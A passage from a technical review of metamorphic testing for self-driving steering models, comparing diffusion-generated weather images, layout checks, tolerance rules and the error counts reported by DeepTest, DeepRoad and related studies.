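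The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step *t* increases, so the picture gradually disappears. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$, usually with a text description as a second input. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by a prompt such as "a road in autumn".

The same model can alter an existing photograph. The software adds noise only up to an intermediate step, then removes it guided by a new prompt. Adding more noise allows the weather to change more, even completely, but preserves less of the original layout, so the road can change too.

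The main advantage of a diffusion model for testers is that it has already been trained on a huge collection of images, so each new kind of weather requires only a new prompt. DeepRoad requires new footage and another round of training. However, diffusion models are slow because each image takes many passes through a large network, and successive frames can look quite different because generation starts from random noise.

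### The digital-twin study

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL to alter frames from Udacity's driving simulator. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a system and its surroundings. The steering model was a DAVE-2 network trained on simulator data from three tracks. (Tony Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang who led DeepRoad.)

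The tests cover three invariance relations. The steering should stay within a tolerance when the background changes slightly, when snow covers part of the road, and when the lane becomes narrower. The tests also compare predictions averaged over a short window of frames, which should reduce the effect of flicker.

The study measures how well violations predict crashes. Its frames come from recorded episodes in which a simulated car crashed in conditions that include night, fog, rain and snow. Stocco and colleagues collected these episodes in 2020 for SelfOracle, a monitor that checks for unusual images while the car drives. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and F1 combines precision with the share of crashes predicted.

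| Method | Crashes predicted, of 196 | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background changed | 137 | 77 of 480 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.668 |
| Snow added | 141 | 72 of 480 | 0.150 | 0.662 | 0.689 |
| Lane narrowed | 135 | 87 of 480 | 0.181 | 0.608 | 0.645 |
| SelfOracle, best version | 108 | 183 of 2,848 | 0.064 | 0.371 | 0.444 |
| DeepRoad | 44 | 250 of 3,901 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.180 |

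Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique's method predicts more of the crashes than the others, and its narrow-lane relation tends to give the earliest warnings. They conclude that it clearly outperforms the other methods, but the precision and F1 scores are not comparable, because the new relations were tested on only 480 crash-free cases and the older methods on thousands. At its false-alarm rate of 0.150, the snow relation would raise about 427 false alarms on SelfOracle's 2,848 crash-free cases, and its F1 would fall to about 0.37, below SelfOracle's 0.44. On DeepRoad's 3,901 cases, its F1 would be about 0.31, still well above DeepRoad's 0.18.

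Even the comparison with DeepRoad may have little to do with the quality of the generated snow. The study doesn't specify which part of DeepRoad it used, and the likelier choice for predicting crashes is the check on incoming images, not the weather generator.

The study doesn't report measuring whether the generated images were realistic or preserved the road layout. Its algorithm includes a step to validate each image but gives no criterion for passing. The model also received a negative prompt, a list of qualities to avoid, which included "distorted" and "unrealistic", but this doesn't show whether the images avoided them.

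The transformation strength of 0.2 is probably the setting that does most to keep the road unchanged. In Stable Diffusion, strength ranges from 0, which returns the original image, to 1, which replaces it entirely. At 0.2 the model mainly changes textures and small details, so the road should stay where it was, but the model also seems unlikely to narrow a lane or cover much of the road with snow. The three relations produced very similar results, as would be expected if the three kinds of altered image were also fairly similar.

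### Checking that the road is still there

Baresi and colleagues measured both realism and road layout. They also tested the driving models online, with the image generator connected to the simulator. This test needs no tolerance on the steering angle because the simulator records whether the car leaves its lane or hits something.

They compared three ways of using diffusion models.

- In instruction-editing, a model called InstructPix2Pix receives the frame and a command such as "change season to autumn", and redraws the whole picture, including the road.
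- In inpainting, Stable Diffusion redraws only what lies outside the road. The simulator supplies an exact map of the road pixels, which stay as they were.
- Inpainting with refinement adds a second pass. The software adds 50% noise to the inpainted picture, and ControlNet redraws all of it, guided by the edges in the original frame.

Inpainting keeps the road's exact shape but also its original lighting, so a night scene can contain a road in daylight. The refinement pass is meant to make the road match its surroundings, but it may change the road's shape.

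Baresi and colleagues listed 52 conditions, including dusk, desert, smoke and several cities. They left out snow and rain because a slippery road may require a different steering angle even when its shape is the same. This is a serious objection to DeepRoad, which tests only snow and rain, and to the snow relation in the digital-twin study.

To check the layout, a second neural network marks every pixel as road or not road. The program compares the road areas before and after the change and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. It discards any image that scores below 0.9, a threshold chosen after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. The check rejected about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under 1% from plain inpainting.

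To test the check, they showed participants 108 pairs of original and altered images, half of which the check had accepted, and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People judged the road the same | People judged it different |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

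Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3% (3 of all 87 pairs). A tester would care more about the accepted images, since only those reach the steering model. The check accepted 54 pairs, of which people confirmed 48 (89%), disagreed with three and were divided on three. This is a good result for an automatic check, though less impressive than a 3% false-positive rate sounds. The check also covers only the outline of the road, so it would miss a faded center line, which the steering model may depend on.

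People rated the realism of single images from 1 to 5. The set contained 18 images from each strategy that had all passed the layout check, along with 18 ordinary simulator frames and 18 real photographs. Of the three strategies, inpainting with refinement scored best, slightly but significantly ahead of plain inpainting (p = 0.02), and instruction-editing scored clearly worst.

Diffusion was too slow for driving, at 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, so Baresi and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to imitate the diffusion model's output, using 2,000 pairs of images for each condition and strategy. The CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run from 15.7 minutes to only 16.0. It should also flicker less, because it doesn't start from fresh random noise for each frame, although they didn't measure flicker. People rated the realism of the diffusion model's images, but not of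 the CycleGAN images used in the driving tests.

The driving tests covered four steering models (DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer design based on a vision transformer) in nine conditions, ranging from a sunny day, close to the training data, to night and dust storms. With three strategies, this made 108 runs of 2,000 simulation steps each. The cars left the lane or collided 600 times, about 20 times the total in the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions, though that ratio doesn't adjust for the number of runs.

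| Steering model | Instruction-editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 |
| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 |

Instruction-editing, the least realistic strategy, accounts for 411 of the 600 failures. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been misled by unrealistic images, which were also further from the training data. Both explanations fit the numbers, so the 411 failures can't be taken as a measure of how the models would cope with real dust storms or darkness. The 92 failures from the most realistic strategy are better evidence, and they still show that a change of scenery can make these models drive off the road. After Baresi and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of original and altered images, failures in the simulator's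 own conditions fell by 35% on average.

Finally, they tried the method in simulated city traffic on InterFuser, a more capable driving system that uses three cameras and a laser scanner. They extended the layout check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles in the original scenes, but in the altered ones it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. The red-light result needs some caution, because the check compares the area each object covers, not its color. If the image generator had dulled a red lamp or changed its color, the traffic light would still have passed the check.

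## How large a change in steering counts as an error

To score a test, the tester must choose the largest difference in steering that still passes. Requiring two angles to be exactly equal doesn't work, because almost any change to the pixels changes the network's output slightly. If a model returns 2.00 degrees on a clear road and 2.03 degrees in fog, an exact-match test reports a violation, although no passenger would feel the difference. Even the sine test needs a small allowance for rounding errors. A programmer can calculate how large those errors may get, but nobody has a similar calculation for steering.

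DeepTest describes a trade-off in choosing the tolerance, because a tight one produces false positives, where the car would have driven acceptably, while a loose one lets bad steering pass. DeepRoad writes its relation with an equals sign but explains it as requiring "approximately the same" direction, and it counts a violation only beyond an error bound. The two papers set the tolerance in quite different ways, which affects what a violation means.

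### DeepTest's tolerance

All the contest models make some errors on ordinary seed images, measured against the human labels. Tian and colleagues allow each transformed image a multiple of that usual error. With $\theta_i$ as the label of seed image *i* and $\hat\theta_i^{\,t}$ as the model's angle for the transformed copy, the rule is

$$(\hat\theta_i^{\,t} - \theta_i)^2 \le \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig},$$

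where $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the model's mean squared error on the seed images and the tester chooses λ. Taking square roots makes the rule easier to read:

$$|\hat\theta_i^{\,t} - \theta_i| \le \sqrt{\lambda}\;\mathrm{RMSE}_{orig}.$$

At λ = 1 the model may be off by up to its usual error, at λ = 4 by up to twice that, and at λ = 9 by up to three times. Tian and colleagues tried every whole number from 1 to 10 and found far fewer violations at the higher values. They used λ = 5 for their detailed results.

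Some seed images would break this rule without any alteration. Because the MSE is the average squared error, up to one image in λ can have a squared error above λ times the MSE, or up to 20% of images at λ = 5. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the share would be about 2.5%, or roughly 140 of the 5,614 images in Udacity's test set. A violation count therefore needs to be compared with the count for unaltered images. Tian and colleagues instead compare average errors. They report an MSE of 0.41 for the violating images and 0.035 for the seed images they were made from, so the alterations did make the steering worse.

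### The tolerance in degrees

A tester needs each model's usual error to convert λ = 5 into degrees. Tian and colleagues measured 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. They called these figures MSEs, but the figures are almost certainly RMSEs, like the contest scores that the ARiSE-Lab scripts are meant to reproduce.

If 1 on the data set's scale means 25 degrees and Chauffeur's 0.06 is an RMSE, its tolerance is √5 × 0.06 = 0.134, or 3.4 degrees. If 0.06 were an MSE, the tolerance would be √(5 × 0.06) = 0.548, or 13.7 degrees.

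| Model | Stated error | Tolerance at λ = 5 if the error is an RMSE | Tolerance at λ = 5 if it is an MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 2.8° | 12.5° |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 3.4° | 13.7° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 5.6° | 17.7° |

Correcting the label may not be enough to recover the tolerance used in the experiments. If the mislabeled figures went into the formula uncorrected, the tests used the wide tolerances in the last column, even though the models' real errors were small. The 0.41 for violating images is compatible with either column. So a DeepTest violation at λ = 5 may mean a departure of either 3 or 13 degrees from the driver's angle.

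On either calculation, Epoch gets the widest tolerance because it is the least accurate model. With the RMSE figures, a deviation of 4 degrees is a violation for Rambo and Chauffeur but a pass for Epoch. A developer could reduce the number of violations by making a model worse on ordinary roads. Scaling the tolerance this way has some justification, since part of any model's measured error comes from the labels and is harmless. But it makes violation counts at the same λ a poor basis for comparing models, because the model with fewer violations may be more robust or may just have a wider tolerance.

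A tolerance can also be too narrow. Rambo's 2.8 degrees is less than the 3 degrees that Ul Haq and colleagues attribute to the driver's small movements, so a model could break the rule on a straight road just by holding the wheel still.

### Comparing with the driver or with the model's own output

DeepTest's rule needs a label for every seed image, twice over. The label is the reference for the transformed image, and the labels together determine the MSE. DeepRoad's rule needs none, because it compares the model's two predictions. Writing $\hat\theta_i$ for the angle on the seed image and *b* for the error bound, Zhang and colleagues count a violation when

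$$|\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_i^{\,t}| > b.$$

A tester can therefore use any road video, including one from a car that never logged its steering.

The two rules can disagree even with the same tolerance. The table uses invented angles, all to the right, and a tolerance of 5 degrees for both rules.

| Driver's label | Output for seed image | Output for transformed image | Compared with the label | Compared with the seed output |
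|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1° | 9° | Violation (9°) | Violation (8°) |
| 0° | 7° | 7° | Violation (7°) | Pass (0°) |
| 10° | 3° | 9° | Pass (1°) | Violation (6°) |

In the middle row, the model's steering was already wrong on the original image and the alteration did not change it, but DeepTest's rule still reports a violation. In the last row, DeepRoad's rule reports a violation even though the alteration brought the model's steering closer to the driver's.

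Strictly speaking, DeepTest's rule is an accuracy test on altered images that reuses the seed images' labels, since the output for an individual seed image affects the rule only through the average. Its advantage over DeepRoad's rule is that a model that always returns 0 will fail on sharp enough bends. DeepRoad's comparison is better at isolating the effect of the weather, which is the purpose of a metamorphic test. A tester who has labels could apply both rules and treat a violation as serious when the output has both changed and moved away from the driver's angle.

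### DeepRoad's bounds

Zhang and colleagues used bounds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees and gave no reason for these values. They applied the same bounds to every model, so their violation counts are easier to compare across models than DeepTest's. But even the 10-degree bound is very loose by DeepTest's standards. It equals 0.4 on DeepTest's steering scale, which is 6.7 times Chauffeur's usual error if 0.06 is its RMSE. For DeepTest to allow a change that large, λ would have to be about 44, and the largest value Tian and colleagues tried was 10.

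However, DeepRoad's angles may not be on that scale. If a model's outputs stay between −25 and 25 degrees, a change can exceed a 40-degree bound only if the steering goes from a sharp turn one way to a sharp turn the other way. Autumn exceeded that bound on thousands of rainy frames, which can hardly all have been sharp turns. Either Zhang and colleagues converted the angles differently or Autumn's outputs went far outside the range. A bound in degrees is hard to interpret without knowing which.

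### The transformation filter

For some image changes, no tolerance is right. If DeepTest rotates a photograph by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may be quite different from the label, and a violation would say little about the model. Tian and colleagues therefore added a filter, which they apply to each kind of change at each setting, such as rotation by 6 degrees. They compute the model's average error on all the images altered in that way, and count violations only if

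$$|\mathrm{MSE}_{(trans,\,param)} - \mathrm{MSE}_{orig}| \le \varepsilon.$$

The tested values of ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, and the detailed results use 0.03. Raising ε admits more kinds of change, which increases the number of reported violations, while raising λ reduces that number.

The filter is circular because its result depends on the model under test. A model's average error can rise because the change has altered the correct steering angle, which makes the test invalid, or because the model performs badly under that change, which is what a tester wants to find out. The filter drops the change in both cases. If a model steered badly in every brightened image, the filter would remove brightening from its tests, and the report would contain no brightness errors.

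DeepTest's filter also limits the failure rate it can report for any one change. If Chauffeur's figures are MSEs, as the formula requires, then with ε = 0.03 the average squared error on the altered images can be at most 0.09. With λ = 5, each violation has a squared error above 0.30. If more than 30% of the images were violations, they alone would push the average above 0.09, and the filter would discard the change. If all the figures are RMSEs, the limit is 45%. DeepTest can therefore report scattered errors from brightening, but it would discard brightening if it made Chauffeur fail on half the images.

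Models may also face different tests, since a change that is dropped from one model's set because the model fails it badly can remain in another's. An independent check on the images avoids this. For example, Baresi and colleagues check road layout with a separate network, so the result for an image is the same whichever steering model is being tested.

Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog, rain or the guided search. For fog and rain, they assumed that the correct angle stays the same. Images from the guided search have gone through several changes, so there is no single change to drop. Testing without the filter avoids the circularity but loses the protection against invalid images. That protection would seem most useful in the guided search, which can combine a rotation with a shear and produce an image for which the driver's label may no longer be right. Tian and colleagues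 did check the reported errors by hand for false positives.

### From degrees to meters

A fixed tolerance in degrees also ignores how fast the car is going. Suppose the model turns the steering wheel *e* degrees too far and holds that error for *t* seconds. At speed *v*, the car drifts sideways from its intended path by about

$$y \approx \frac{(vt)^2}{2L}\,\tan\!\left(\frac{e}{r}\right),$$

where *L* is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, and *r* is the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. Assume a wheelbase of 2.8 meters and a ratio of 15, which are plausible for a family car. An error of 10 degrees at the steering wheel then turns the front wheels by only 0.67 degrees.

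| Speed | Sideways drift after 2 seconds with a 10° error | Error that causes a drift of 0.5 m in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.2 m | 24° |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.8 m | 6° |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 3.3 m | 1.5° |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 7.5 m | 0.7° |

The drift grows with the square of the speed. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.7-meter lane has just under a meter to spare on each side. With a 10-degree error, DeepRoad's tightest bound, it would reach the line after about one second at 20 m/s, but only after more than four seconds at 5 m/s. That bound would therefore be far too loose on a highway, though reasonable in a parking lot.

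How long a steering error lasts matters as much as the car's speed. At the Udacity camera's 20 frames per second, an error on a single frame lasts 0.05 seconds. At 20 m/s, a 10-degree error moves the car sideways by about 2 millimeters in that time, and the model can correct it on the next frame. Forty such errors in a row cause the 3.3-meter drift in the table. DeepTest and DeepRoad count frames, so forty isolated errors count the same as forty consecutive ones.

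The calculation also depends on whether the angle is measured at the steering wheel or the front wheels. Tian and colleagues define it at the front wheels, with a maximum of 25 degrees. If that is right, a 10-degree error is fifteen times larger than the table assumes. It would carry the car about 3 meters sideways in 2 seconds even at 5 m/s, and at 20 m/s the turn would be too tight for ordinary tires to grip. Rambo's tolerance of 2.8 degrees would allow a drift of about 14 meters in 2 seconds at that speed, so even DeepTest's narrowest tolerance at λ = 5 would be much too wide for fast roads.

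A tester could set a limit on drift in meters and calculate the corresponding steering angle for each frame. The Udacity recordings seem to contain the speeds needed for this calculation, since Oinar and Kim report that the winning model, Komanda, learned to predict speed along with steering. The resulting tolerance would still not account for the width of the lane or whether the error steers the car toward oncoming traffic or an empty shoulder.

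### Measuring the quality of the driving

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, object more broadly to fixed thresholds of this kind, with DeepTest and DeepRoad among their examples. They call these thresholds "context-unaware" and argue that a threshold unrelated to the driving task is a poor indicator of how well a car drives. They also consider crashes and departures from the road too coarse a measure, since a car can drive badly for a long time without either.

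They looked for alternatives in research on human drivers, which often measures how much worse people drive when they are tired or on the phone. They collected 126 metrics there, including the car's distance from the center of the lane, the variation in its speed and the number of times it crosses a line. They could measure 26 of them in Udacity's driving simulator, which has no other traffic.

Jahangirova and colleagues tested which metrics agree with human judgment. They recorded a DAVE-2 model and deliberately damaged copies that drove visibly worse on three simulated tracks, then asked 63 people to rate clips of 10 to 15 seconds from 1 to 5. Agreement among the raters was mostly only "fair" on a standard scale, and the researchers dropped two of the twelve questionnaires because agreement on them was even lower. The remaining data gave average ratings for 96 clips. A negative correlation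 in the table means that people gave lower ratings when the metric was higher.

| Metric | Lake Track | Jungle Track | Mountain Track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane center | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
| Variation in steering angle | −0.67 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Average steering angle | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

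The distance from the lane center had the strongest correlation with the ratings overall. The average steering angle had almost none across all tracks, but it had significant correlations with opposite signs on two of them. Clips with a larger average angle got lower ratings on the Lake Track, which has gentle bends, and higher ratings on the Jungle Track, which has very narrow curves. The same steering can evidently be good on one road and bad on another. This is only indirect evidence against DeepTest's and DeepRoad's rules, because the metric is the steering angle itself, while the rules concern the error in that angle.

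Jahangirova and colleagues then used the metrics as a test oracle. They divided the Lake Track into sectors and set a limit for each metric from the values that an undamaged DAVE-2 reached. Exceeding any limit raises an alarm. Like DeepTest's rule, this takes the tolerance from a model's normal behavior, but the limits learned from DAVE-2 are also used to judge another model, Chauffeur. The researchers tested these limits on an undamaged Chauffeur and on 33 damaged copies, leaving out any that crashed or crossed a line, since those are easy to detect.

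A single metric detected only one of the 33 damaged copies of Chauffeur. Two metrics together detected all of them, but raised false alarms in 2 sectors (7%) when the undamaged Chauffeur drove. A copy counted as detected if it raised an alarm in even one sector, so by that standard the undamaged Chauffeur would count as damaged too. The settings with no false alarms are the fairer test, and the best of them used seven metrics and detected 24 of the 33 (73%). That figure is probably somewhat optimistic as well, because Jahangirova and colleagues tried many combinations and compared them on the same Chauffeur runs.

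Most of these metrics are unavailable in offline testing, where the model's steering never moves the car. A tester could estimate the drift from the steering error and the recorded speed, but would have to guess how long the error would last.

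## What the tests reported on the Udacity models

Tian and colleagues report 6,339 erroneous behaviors in Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. Each is a violation on a single transformed image. Rambo produced 4,112 of them, or 65%, on images with added fog.

### DeepTest's errors by model and image change

| Image change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
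| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | – | 43 |
| Rotation | – | 13 | – | 13 |
| Scaling | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| Shear | – | – | 23 | 23 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | – | 56 |
| *All seven simple changes* | *152* | *129* | *49* | *330* |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

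These numbers are best quoted from the tables in the DeepTest paper, not from its text. In the text of the latest version, Tian and colleagues swap the error counts for rain and fog, giving 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog, and they give 821 for the guided search. Both tables show the larger number for fog, and the total of 6,339 requires 820 for the guided search, so the text is almost certainly wrong. They also report more than 1,000 errors from images guided by neuron coverage, but the guided search reaches that number only at λ = 1 or λ = 2.

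The transformation filter has little influence on the total, because the seven simple changes it applies to supply only 330 of the errors. The other 95% come from fog, rain and the guided search. (Tian and colleagues judged 130 of all the errors to be false positives.)

Tian and colleagues read the two dashes in the shear row as an absence of errors, but a dash could also mean that the filter had dropped every setting of that change for that model. The filter did exclude some violations, since raising ε from 0.03 to 0.05 lets more settings through and nearly doubles the errors from simple changes, from 330 to 641.

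### Why fog hurt Rambo and rain hurt Chauffeur

Rambo has 152 times as many errors in fog as in rain, while Chauffeur has more in rain (650) than in fog (201). Tian and colleagues note that some models are more prone to errors under certain changes, but they don't explain why. The difference may come from how each model prepares its input, though this is only an inference.

Rambo's input is the difference between consecutive frames. Suppose a lane marking's edge moves between two frames and one pixel goes from 110 to 230, a difference of 120. If a filter mixes each frame half and half with the same gray layer, the gray cancels in the subtraction, but the difference shrinks to 60. All other differences between the frames are halved too. Rain drawn as the same streaks on every frame would mostly cancel, which would explain why Rambo had only 27 errors in the rain test. If the streaks moved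 from frame to frame, they wouldn't cancel, and the low count would need another explanation.

Chauffeur's histogram equalization would restore most of the contrast lost when a frame is blended with uniform gray, because blending leaves the brightness ranking of the pixels unchanged. It can't remove rain streaks, because they change which pixels are brightest. It also can't undo clipping, which may be why brightness causes 97 of Chauffeur's 152 errors from simple changes. DeepTest's fog isn't perfectly uniform, so equalization would explain only part of the pattern.

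If this explanation is right, most of Rambo's 4,112 errors in fog have the same cause, and a developer might remove many of them by rescaling the frame differences.

### How the total changes with the tolerance

Tian and colleagues give counts for all ten values of λ they tried. The table shows six of these, all at ε = 0.03, with the totals added up.

| λ | Simple changes | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total |
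|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 89 | 287 | 3,732 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 | 3,464 |

The same steering angles can therefore yield about 39,700 errors or about 3,500 with a fairly modest change in tolerance. For Chauffeur, the tolerance rises from 1.5 degrees at λ = 1 to 4.7 degrees at λ = 10 if the model's stated error is an RMSE, or from 6.1 to 19.4 degrees if it is an MSE.

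The low end of the range is weak evidence about the effect of the image changes. At λ = 1, if errors follow a normal distribution, about 32% of unaltered images would violate the rule too. The filter also keeps only simple changes that leave the average error close to its level on unaltered images. A large share of the 23,391 errors from simple changes therefore probably comes from inaccuracy that the models already show on ordinary frames.

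Raising λ also filters out the smaller errors. Only 1% of the rain errors at λ = 1 remain at λ = 10, compared with 31% of the fog errors and 52% of those from the guided search. Fog looks about one and a half times as harmful as rain at the tightest tolerance and about 44 times as harmful at the loosest. The large errors from the guided search warrant some caution, because the seed image's label is least likely to be right for the images that search produces.

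The choice of ε matters much less. At λ = 5, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 changes the total only from 6,104 to 6,650. One printed count at ε = 0.05 must be wrong. The errors from simple changes rise from 3,376 at λ = 3 to 4,884 at λ = 4, then fall to 641 at λ = 5, but raising λ loosens the tolerance and can never add violations. The fog count at λ = 4 is also 4,884, so that number was probably copied into the wrong column. The counts at ε = 0.03 show no such jump.

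### Counts without rates

Tian and colleagues don't give the number of tests behind the error count in any row, so the counts are hard to interpret. Rambo's 4,112 errors in fog, for example, could be most of the foggy images or a small share of them.

An error rate for the guided search would be a guess. The search produced 89, 65 and 666 errors, and it made 254, 221 and 864 images in the coverage experiment. Each error count is smaller than the corresponding image count, so the errors could come from those images, but Tian and colleagues never state that they do. They may have run the search again with other seed images.

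Without error rates, it is also hard to compare image changes. If all ten brightness settings were tested on the same frames, brightness changes could have caused up to ten errors per frame before the filter removed some settings, while fog may have been tested only once per frame.

### DeepRoad's counts

Zhang and colleagues, who tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman, don't state the number of frames behind each violation count either, but it was probably 20,826 for each model in each kind of weather. Their formula adds up the violations over the whole driving data set, and they list two Udacity test recordings, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. The published paper also lists 33,805 training images, but the preprint gives the same violation counts and lists only the test recordings, so the training images probably weren't included. The percentages below are out of 20,826 frames.

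| Weather and model | Above 10° | Above 20° | Above 30° | Above 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 (55.9%) | 11,602 (55.7%) | 11,388 (54.7%) | 10,239 (49.2%) |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 (23.2%) | 2,105 (10.1%) | 1,093 (5.2%) | 653 (3.1%) |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 (1.6%) | 115 (0.6%) | 45 (0.2%) | 14 (0.1%) |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 (25.3%) | 5,279 (25.3%) | 5,279 (25.3%) | 5,279 (25.3%) |
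| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 (3.4%) | 175 (0.8%) | 94 (0.5%) | 71 (0.3%) |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 (3.1%) | 92 (0.4%) | 23 (0.1%) | 0 (0%) |

Autumn accounts for most of the violations, as Rambo did in DeepTest, with 72% of the total at the 10-degree bound and 95% at the 40-degree bound.

Snow causes clearly more violations than rain for Chauffeur at every bound. For Rwightman, rain causes about twice as many violations as snow at 10 degrees but slightly fewer at 20, so rain seems to disturb this model more often but less severely.

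Chauffeur is the only model in both studies, and its rain counts are similar: 650 in DeepTest and 710 in DeepRoad. This is probably a coincidence, because the studies used different rain, tolerances and reference angles.

### Autumn in the rain

Autumn has 5,279 violations in rain at every bound from 10 to 40 degrees, so on every frame rain changed its steering either by 10 degrees or less or by more than 40. A model that merely steers less accurately in rain should produce errors of many sizes, as Chauffeur does. Chauffeur's count falls from 710 to 71 over the same range. Autumn's count in snow also falls unusually little, by 12%.

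Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the repeated number, but they suggest that Autumn's counts are high in general because it relies purely on a CNN and, unlike a recurrent network, doesn't use earlier frames. This explanation is not very convincing, because Epoch is also a CNN without memory and had the fewest errors of the three models in DeepTest, though under different tests. Autumn also doesn't entirely ignore earlier frames, since it uses optical flow, and O'Reilly's programming guide notes that software needs two images to compute that.

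That input suggests another explanation, though this too is an inference. If the generated rain flickers from frame to frame, it adds false motion to the flow, and a patch of wet road that slides sideways may look like a bend. The sunny frames have no such motion, so the two steering angles could differ widely even if Autumn would steer well in real rain.

Corrupted flow could explain why Autumn does so much worse than the other models, but it doesn't by itself explain why the count never changes. An output that gets stuck near one value on rainy frames would explain the constant count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autumn's angles are between −15 and 15 degrees on sunny frames and about 60 degrees on every rainy frame. Every difference is then between about 45 and 75 degrees, and the count is the same at all four bounds. Corrupted flow might cause the output to get stuck, but so might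 a mistake in the software that prepares the images.

Autumn's 5,279 rain violations at the 10-degree bound are also 94% of 5,614, the length of the shorter test recording. Autumn may have failed on nearly all of that recording and on none of the longer one, which would be strange. Or the rain test may have covered only the shorter recording. In that case, the rain percentages in the table are too low by a factor of 3.7, and those at the 10-degree bound should be 94% for Autumn, 13% for Chauffeur and 12% for Rwightman. The snow test must have included the longer recording, because Autumn's 11,635 violations in snow exceed the length of the shorter one.

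A fairly simple experiment could help to find the cause. UNIT, the image converter in DeepRoad, can also encode a sunny frame and decode it as sunny, which passes the image through a generator without changing the weather. If Autumn also steered wrongly on those frames, the conversion would be at fault, not the rain. Plotting Autumn's angles on the rainy frames would show whether the output was stuck. Until someone rules out these possibilities, Autumn's counts are weak evidence about how it would drive in bad weather.

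### Ranking the models

In both studies, the models that did better in the Udacity challenge had more violations. DeepTest reports 4,854 errors for Rambo, which came second in the contest, 1,092 for Chauffeur, which came third, and 393 for Epoch, which came sixth. In DeepRoad's results, Rwightman has the fewest violations in every column, although Autumn and Chauffeur finished above it in the contest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method can measure how robust different driving models are, and that the ordinary Udacity images would hardly have revealed Autumn's weakness.

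These counts don't establish that greater accuracy on sunny roads makes a model less robust in bad weather, though that would be an important result. In DeepTest, Epoch's lower accuracy gives it a tolerance about twice as wide as Rambo's if the stated errors are RMSEs. The order also depends heavily on the fog images. Without them, Chauffeur has the most errors (891), followed by Rambo (742) and Epoch (258).

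DeepRoad's ranking is fairer because every model has the same bounds, but a model that hardly responds to the road will still look robust. Few violations combined with a low error on the sunny frames would be good evidence of robustness, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurately Rwightman steered on the frames they used.

Zhang and colleagues call the Udacity data set relatively small and the models quite simple, and they expect that a more complicated model with enough training data would have far fewer violations.

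### Frames and defects

DeepTest and DeepRoad each report thousands of errors, but they count every image separately, and the images come from very little driving. DeepRoad's 20,826 test frames cover about 17 minutes at the Udacity camera's 20 frames per second. At the same rate, Rambo's 4,112 errors in fog cover less than three and a half minutes of driving, if DeepTest made one foggy copy of each frame.

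Neighboring frames are nearly identical. At 20 meters per second the car moves one meter between frames, so whatever confuses a model in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. A shadow across the road that misleads a model for three seconds would produce 60 violations, or 600 if the tester tries ten brightness settings on each frame and the model fails on all of them.

Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. In rain, at the 10-degree bound, Chauffeur has 54 more violations than Rwightman, which amounts to less than three seconds of video. A single bend could account for the gap, and the order might reverse on a different stretch of road.

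Defects are harder to count in a neural network than in ordinary software. If a sine routine gives the wrong sign for 5,000 negative inputs because of one faulty line, the programmer records one bug and fixes the line. A neural network has no such line, and it isn't obvious what should count as one defect. Tian and colleagues call their 6,339 errors "unique", but their method doesn't group images that fail for the same reason. The errors fall into 22 combinations of a model with either an image change or guided search. The number of defects may still not be 22, because a combination may contain several weaknesses or share a weakness with other combinations.

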